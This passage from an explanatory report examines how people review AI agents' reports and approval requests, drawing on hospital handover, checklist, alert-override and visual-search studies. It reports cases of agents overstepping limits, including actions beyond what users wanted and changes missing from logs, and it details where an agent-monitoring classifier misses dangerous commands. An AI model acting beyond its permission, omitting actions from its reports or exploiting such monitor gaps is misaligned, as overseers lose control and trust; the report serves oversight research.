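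Results for other AI systems are more encouraging. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) lists several designs for checking AI output, including warnings, displayed reasoning and apologies, and reports that they often improved error detection, speed or how favourably people viewed the system. These results may not apply to agent reports, because the designs were mostly for generative AI in general, and an agent's report can depend on dozens of actions that the reader never saw.

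### Handing over patients in a fixed format

At a hospital shift handover, the outgoing doctors summarise their patients for the incoming ones. Like someone reviewing an agent report, the incoming doctors must rely on an account of work they didn't see. But they mainly need to understand the patient's condition and what to do next, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether the agent's work is right. Handover studies are therefore better evidence about missing information than about catching a sender's mistakes.

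The best-known handover format is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. The last part is a kind of readback, in which the incoming doctor restates the main points. Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied the introduction of I-PASS among trainee doctors at nine hospitals in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Per 100 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the change.

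The study compared the same children's wards before and after the programme, with no control group, so other changes could have contributed. The nurses who collected error reports knew which period they were in, but the doctors who classified the errors did not. The rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed (3.0 events per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after), which is reassuring because it should also have fallen if the nurses had become less thorough.

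Doctors at all nine hospitals used more of the format, but errors fell significantly at only six. One hospital's error rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction would be about 17% instead of 23%. Medication errors, which made up nearly half of all errors at the start, didn't fall significantly.

The format was also only one part of the programme. Doctors attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-playing session, and could take a computer course. Senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback, and posters promoted the new method. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which parts mattered most. A company that gave its agents five new headings would be copying only the format, which is the easiest part to adopt.

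*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018), a randomised trial of a different programme, found no reduction in errors. Nine hospital teams in Vancouver received a 45-minute training session, a format to follow, and a fixed time and place for handovers, while nine other teams carried on as usual. The trained teams handed over about a third more patients, but errors affected 4.8% of those patients, compared with 4.1% in the other group. The trial recorded only 20 errors in total, so its results are compatible with the programme doing anything from halving the risk of error to nearly tripling it.

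Later studies of I-PASS often measured whether doctors followed the format, which is easier than counting the errors it prevents. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 electronic handovers and found that doctors still followed the format much more closely after 18 months than before the intervention. Readmissions within 30 or 90 days didn't change significantly. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, from a Sudanese teaching hospital, also reports improvements in each part of the format.

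Other evidence is more positive. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites research that found lasting safety improvements in a range of settings, but notes that it's less clear whether experienced doctors will keep using I-PASS. People who review agent reports every day might also stop using a format once training ends.

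### Which handover errors fell

A total count of medical errors doesn't show whether a format supplies missing information or corrects wrong information. *Reducing Errors in Transition from Acute Stroke Hospitalization to Inpatient Rehabilitation* (Hill, Varma and colleagues, 2015) looked at particular kinds of information. When a stroke patient moved to a rehabilitation hospital, the admitting doctor began telephoning the discharging doctor to discuss a standard list of topics. The study compared the records of 50 patients from before this change with 52 from after it.

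| Patients whose records had errors in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the stroke | 92% | 74% |
| Cause of the stroke | 54% | 30% |
| Critical medication | 42% | 23% |
| Follow-up appointments and tests | 20% | 23% |

Most of the errors about severity and cause were omissions, so the calls seem to have helped mainly by supplying missing information. Medication errors were more often wrong entries, such as an incorrect dose, and medication records improved too. Follow-up errors did not fall, even though the standard list included outstanding tests, so including an item on the list doesn't guarantee that it gets passed on.

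The study is small and has no control group, and one researcher judged all the records, knowing which period each patient belonged to. It also assumed that every call took place. The results support using fixed slots to prevent omissions, but a telephone call, unlike a form, let the admitting doctor ask about anything unclear. The discharging doctor had treated the patient and could look up the answer. An agent can also answer questions, but it may repeat a mistake from its report.

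### When the summary itself is wrong

People wrote the summaries in the second and third Magentic-UI studies. In ordinary use, software would have to write them, and could add its own errors. HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages and passages it shows, and Zhang and colleagues measured some of the errors this introduces.

Human annotators had marked 211 pages in the 96 runs as relevant to checking the answers. The model missed 29 of them (14%) and selected 45 that the annotators hadn't marked. The annotators also rejected 86 of the 532 passages it highlighted (16%). Some of those passages weren't on the page, because the model had mistaken reasoning for page content.

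A missing page is more serious than an invented passage, because a reader can discover the invention by looking for the passage on the page, but nothing in the summary shows that a page is missing. HANSEL's model is instructed to leave out blocked pages and abandoned searches. This keeps the evidence short, but it could also remove the agent's failed attempt to find a price for the Park Hotel. The annotators left out such pages too, so the 14% doesn't count their absence as an error.

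A summary can also overgeneralise by dropping a condition. For example, "£25 a head for a half day" might become "£25 a head", and "the cheaper of the two venues with prices" might become "the cheapest venue". HANSEL's error rates don't measure this problem, because its model copies exact text instead of rewriting it. A summary that drops a condition may reassure readers, as incomplete comments on code did in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues.

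Links can let readers check a summary, but how much they help depends on where they lead. In the third Magentic-UI study, the requirements linked to the agent's trace, which could also be wrong, and participants still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. A link to the venue's own price list would help the office manager more than a link to the agent's note of the price, provided she opens it and the page hasn't changed since the agent visited.

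Links can also reveal some gaps. One agent in the HANSEL data named a bar near a Philadelphia museum from "domain knowledge", without finding the answer on any page. A reviewer who saw an answer with no supporting pages would have good reason to check further. But most incomplete searches still produce some evidence to show the reviewer. Four participants in the third Magentic-UI study said they would still want to use a search engine to confirm the answer or check for missing information.

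## Do approval steps catch errors or become routine?

Approval steps can become routine very quickly. In the largest test with a coding agent, people approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands planted among ordinary requests. That test is direct evidence about approving an agent's actions, but the likely explanations come mostly from experiments in which people search images. Most of the evidence on whether checklists and second checks prevent harm comes from hospitals.

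### What people approve, and when

Agent products use confirmation steps at several points. A coding agent may ask permission to run a command, and many agents ask the user to approve a plan. When the work is finished, the user may approve the whole report, tick items on a list or pass it to a second reviewer. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

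The timing of an approval step affects which errors a person can catch. Suppose the office manager's agent asks, "Pay a £500 deposit to the Mill Room?" She can refuse if she isn't ready to commit. But the request doesn't include the catering price, so even careful reading wouldn't show her that the £25 is for a half day. She could catch that error when she signs off the report, but by then the agent will have paid the deposit.

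Sign-off can't catch an action that the report leaves out. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at a networking company, gives an invented example in which an agent makes three extra changes that don't appear in its logs.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approved 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the figure at 93%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, though some of those rejections were probably requests for a different plan rather than objections to a mistake.

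A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. If q is the share of requests that are dangerous, the approval rate is 1 − [qH + (1 − q)F], where the user rejects a share H of dangerous requests and a share F of safe requests. When q is small, H hardly affects the approval rate. The table shows two invented users who each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous.

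| | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Careless user | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |

To tell these users apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous, either by planting some or by tracing later damage back to an approval.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the requests tiresome. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. This isn't always careless, because someone who runs an agent on a spare computer with nothing valuable on it may have little to lose.

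### The test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and had them use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not that the test was about approvals.

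Testers rejected only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They rejected about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a software classifier judges each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage. Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers rejected safe commands, so their d′ is unknown. It also has an interest in the result, because auto mode is its product. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to repetition, since a tester who approves everything without reading will reach the fiftieth request sooner than a careful one.

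Results from ordinary use point the same way. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

### Repeated prompts

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them the same computer security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling, but it fell less when the warnings changed in appearance.

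The drop in brain activity fits the decline among Anthropic's testers, though it isn't a measure of wrong decisions. It also suggests that people can stop looking properly at requests long before the fiftieth one. A new colour or layout may bring back some attention, but it gives the user no more information about whether the command is safe.

### Rare errors

Even someone who looks carefully at every report may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

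If reviewers behaved the same way with 1,000 reports from each of two agents, they would miss 35 of the poor agent's 500 faulty reports and 3 of the good agent's 10. The good agent would still be much safer to use. It would produce one-fiftieth as many faulty reports, but about one-twelfth as many would get past the reviewer.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists, too, miss more cancers when cancer is rare. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the later session.

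In the later session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight, according to AuntMinnie's *Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer*. The seven are the stronger evidence, because at least one of six readers has a good chance of spotting even a difficult case. No real patients were waiting for results in the later session, so readers may also have been more willing to report cancer.

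The rarity of each kind of error also matters. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examines a screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these very rare items and 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Someone who often finds wrong prices in an agent's reports may therefore still overlook the first unauthorised payment.

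Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites several experiments in which d′, a measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets, stayed the same when targets became rare, and people only became less willing to say that they saw one.

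*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. The researchers asked 60 people to look for a T of a particular colour among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. People whose minds wandered also took longer to decide that no target was present, so a slow review isn't necessarily a careful one. The result relies on people's reports of their own thoughts, and the researchers couldn't control whose minds wandered.

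None of these experiments used agent reports, where an error may not be visible on the page. But if the effect carries over, the miss rate in everyday work may be higher than the 61% in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, because people who use a reliable agent see errors much less often than the participants did.

### Tired and accountable reviewers

Checking also takes effort. *When Help Hurts*, on CHI 2026 map, summarises an experiment in which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people three Python tasks and compared three ways of using the same coding assistant (suggestions in the code, a chat window and structured prompts) with having no assistant. With the assistant, people had a lower workload, finished faster and wrote more correct code.

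But the assistant also gave people more to check. Fan and colleagues estimated this "verification load" from failed runs, rewritten code, pauses, switches and the time before someone first ran the code. The load partly explained why stress and fatigue increased from task to task. The estimate is indirect, since a pause could mean checking or daydreaming, and it doesn't count missed errors. The study also covered little more than a single session, so it can't show the effects of checking an agent's work every day for a year.

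*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that using an AI assistant to understand code increased workload by a similar amount for experienced and less experienced programmers. People still had to read the code, and they also had to compare it with the AI's explanation. Fan and colleagues found a lower overall workload with an assistant that writes code, possibly because it takes over part of the job.

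People may check a result more carefully when they are responsible for it. One developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". The developer also said that working with AI was harder than before. Interviews like this show that accountability takes effort, but they don't measure how many more errors people catch.

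Search experiments give only modest evidence that accountability reduces misses. Kunar and colleagues tested whether signing a pledge to do their best would reduce the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. With 20 people in each condition, the pledge reduced the effect when people searched for letters, but not when they searched mammograms for cancer. Telling participants about the medical importance of the mammogram task did reduce misses, but they were not doctors, who presumably know this already. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which filming people improved their searches overall but didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect. A signature box at the end of an agent report is easy to add, but these results give little reason to rely on one.

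### Overridden alerts and surgical checklists

Hospitals have used confirmation steps long enough for researchers to study how people respond to them. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn about an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found override rates from 49% to 96%.

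As with approvals, an override rate alone doesn't show whether the doctors were wrong. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, had reviewers judge whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. At those rates, prescribers would wrongly override about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

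The best-known conflicting results in this field come from studies of checklists. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared almost 4,000 patients before the checklist was introduced with almost 4,000 afterwards, at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

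*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The death rate was 0.71% in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and 0.65% in the three months after. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

Chance explains only part of the difference. The Ontario result is compatible with a cut in deaths of up to about 20%, which would be worthwhile, but not with the near halving in the earlier study. Ontario's patients also already had a lower risk of dying, so there may have been fewer deaths for the checklist to prevent. Neither study had a separate control group, and the earlier one covered only eight hospitals, so other changes during the study could have had a large effect on its result.

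How hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. At the eight hospitals, local teams received training and researchers collected data on what the staff did. The share of patients who received all six basic safety measures rose from 34% to 57%. In Ontario, hospitals reported very high use of the checklist, but a completed form doesn't show that the team stopped and talked.

Many of the surgical items also prompt an action. If the team reaches the line about antibiotics and nobody has given them, someone can give them right away. An item such as "sources checked" would work similarly for the office manager only if it made her open the price list. But she could tick it truthfully after just glancing at the names of the two sources.

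### Fewer requests, aimed at the risky actions

The obvious remedy for habituation is to ask for approval less often. If the software drops mostly safe requests, a larger share of the remaining ones will be dangerous, which should also weaken the low-prevalence effect.

In auto mode, Claude Code can generally search and read files without asking, and can edit files within the project because the user can review and undo those edits. The classifier checks everything else, such as shell commands and changes to files elsewhere. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most paid individual and team plans, so fewer users now approve each action.

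The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. The second uses more reasoning to check anything the first flags. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
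| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a person reviews only what the software flags. At these rates, the first stage alone would send the person about 9 dangerous actions and 84 safe ones, while both stages together would send about 8 dangerous actions and 4 safe ones. Adding the second stage avoids nearly all of the unnecessary reviews, but about two dangerous actions go ahead unreviewed. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it represents only about nine misses, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%.

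In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a code change, which doesn't clearly include permission to overwrite the project's history. The user could easily settle that question if the software prompted them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

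Some users already decide whether to approve each step based on the risk. A developer called Kai, quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, lets the agent run without approvals on his own code. When it reviews a colleague's code for him, he approves each step because a mistake would affect other people.

How much checking this saves depends on how well the software picks the doubtful cases. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For a report, software might prompt the office manager to confirm only the catering price and the number of venues, because the answer depends on both. She would save time, but she would be even less likely to notice an error in anything the software didn't flag.

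### Planting errors on purpose

Another way to deal with rare errors is to add fake ones so that people encounter errors more often. Airport security systems in many countries insert images of guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags, and show a message as soon as the screener spots one. Managers use the results to monitor screeners and decide who needs more training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether such planted targets help people find the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. They did this both with and without 50 extra displays that gave feedback. For about half of the students, the extra displays were scattered through the task and all contained a T. The other students got the extra displays in a single block, and half of those displays contained a T.

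Both versions helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But students took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no target (2.99 seconds, up from 2.76), and they had 20% more displays to search. False alarms may be a bigger problem in other settings. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback also reduced misses but increased false alarms.

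The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues' participants looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Eye tracking showed that people got better at looking towards items that resembled the frequently planted letter, but didn't inspect more of the display. A company that plants only wrong prices in its agents' reports may therefore train reviewers to find wrong prices but do little to help them notice a missing venue.

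Feedback seems to matter less than the number of targets. The fourth experiment suggested that planted targets help because people come to expect more targets. Lying to people about their performance is not a good substitute for planting targets. Kunar and colleagues told some people that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, whatever their real score. These people missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) didn't improve. When the false feedback also covered false alarms, misses didn't fall and false alarms still rose.

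American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes a consultant, Leigh Coney, who recommends planting errors in the AI output that bank staff review, then sharing the results anonymously with the team. He has no figures on how well this works. Planting errors would at least let the bank estimate its own miss rate, which it can't do from approval records. If reviewers missed 16 of 40 planted errors, the estimate would be 40%, with a plausible range from about a quarter to just over half. Someone would have to remove every planted error afterwards, including those nobody caught.

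In the coding experiment, attention seemed to fade after a single correct task, so one planted error a month may be too few to keep people alert.

### A second pair of eyes

If two people check a report independently and each misses 40% of errors, both will miss a given error only 16% of the time. If the second person trusts the first instead of checking, the pair will still miss 40%. A second check also takes another person's time and increases false rejections. If each person independently rejects 10% of correct reports and one rejection is enough to send a report back, the pair will return 19% of correct reports.

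Nurses often double-check medicines before giving them, but studies conflict on whether this catches errors. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulation. All of the nurses who worked with a second checker noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54% of those who checked alone. Nurses with a second checker also noticed a wrong dose more often (33% against 9%), though chance could explain that difference. The trial had only 43 pairs of nurses.

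Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, the error rate wasn't clearly lower for doses that got one than for doses that didn't. But only about 1% of those doses got an independent check. In more than 90% of cases, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, or the two worked it out together. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, errors were less common. They may have chosen the doses that worried them, or paid more attention because the check wasn't routine. A review by Koyama and colleagues (2020), *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little good evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors.

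Experiments on rare targets are no clearer. Becker and colleagues describe the results for two searchers as mixed, and reviews disagree about whether the pairs in one 2007 experiment did better. Those pairs worked together, which might have made them less useful than two people searching separately.

Two checkers can also miss the same errors without talking to each other. In Anthropic's test, the dangerous commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. The people rejected 137 of the 937 that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

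Peer review of scientific papers also suggests what extra reviewers might contribute. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training courses helped only a little. Reviewers of the same paper also tend to disagree, with an average agreement of 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that disagreement is about taste, but some may be because they notice different problems, in which case a second reviewer would find errors the first missed.

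A second reviewer is more likely to be independent if they don't see the first person's verdict or the agent's explanation. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its classifier reads, partly so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. When the company left in those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on the real cases of agents going too far. The office manager could similarly give a colleague the Mill Room's price list, without the report's £25 figure, and ask what catering costs for a full day. The colleague would have to find the price themselves, which would take a few minutes.
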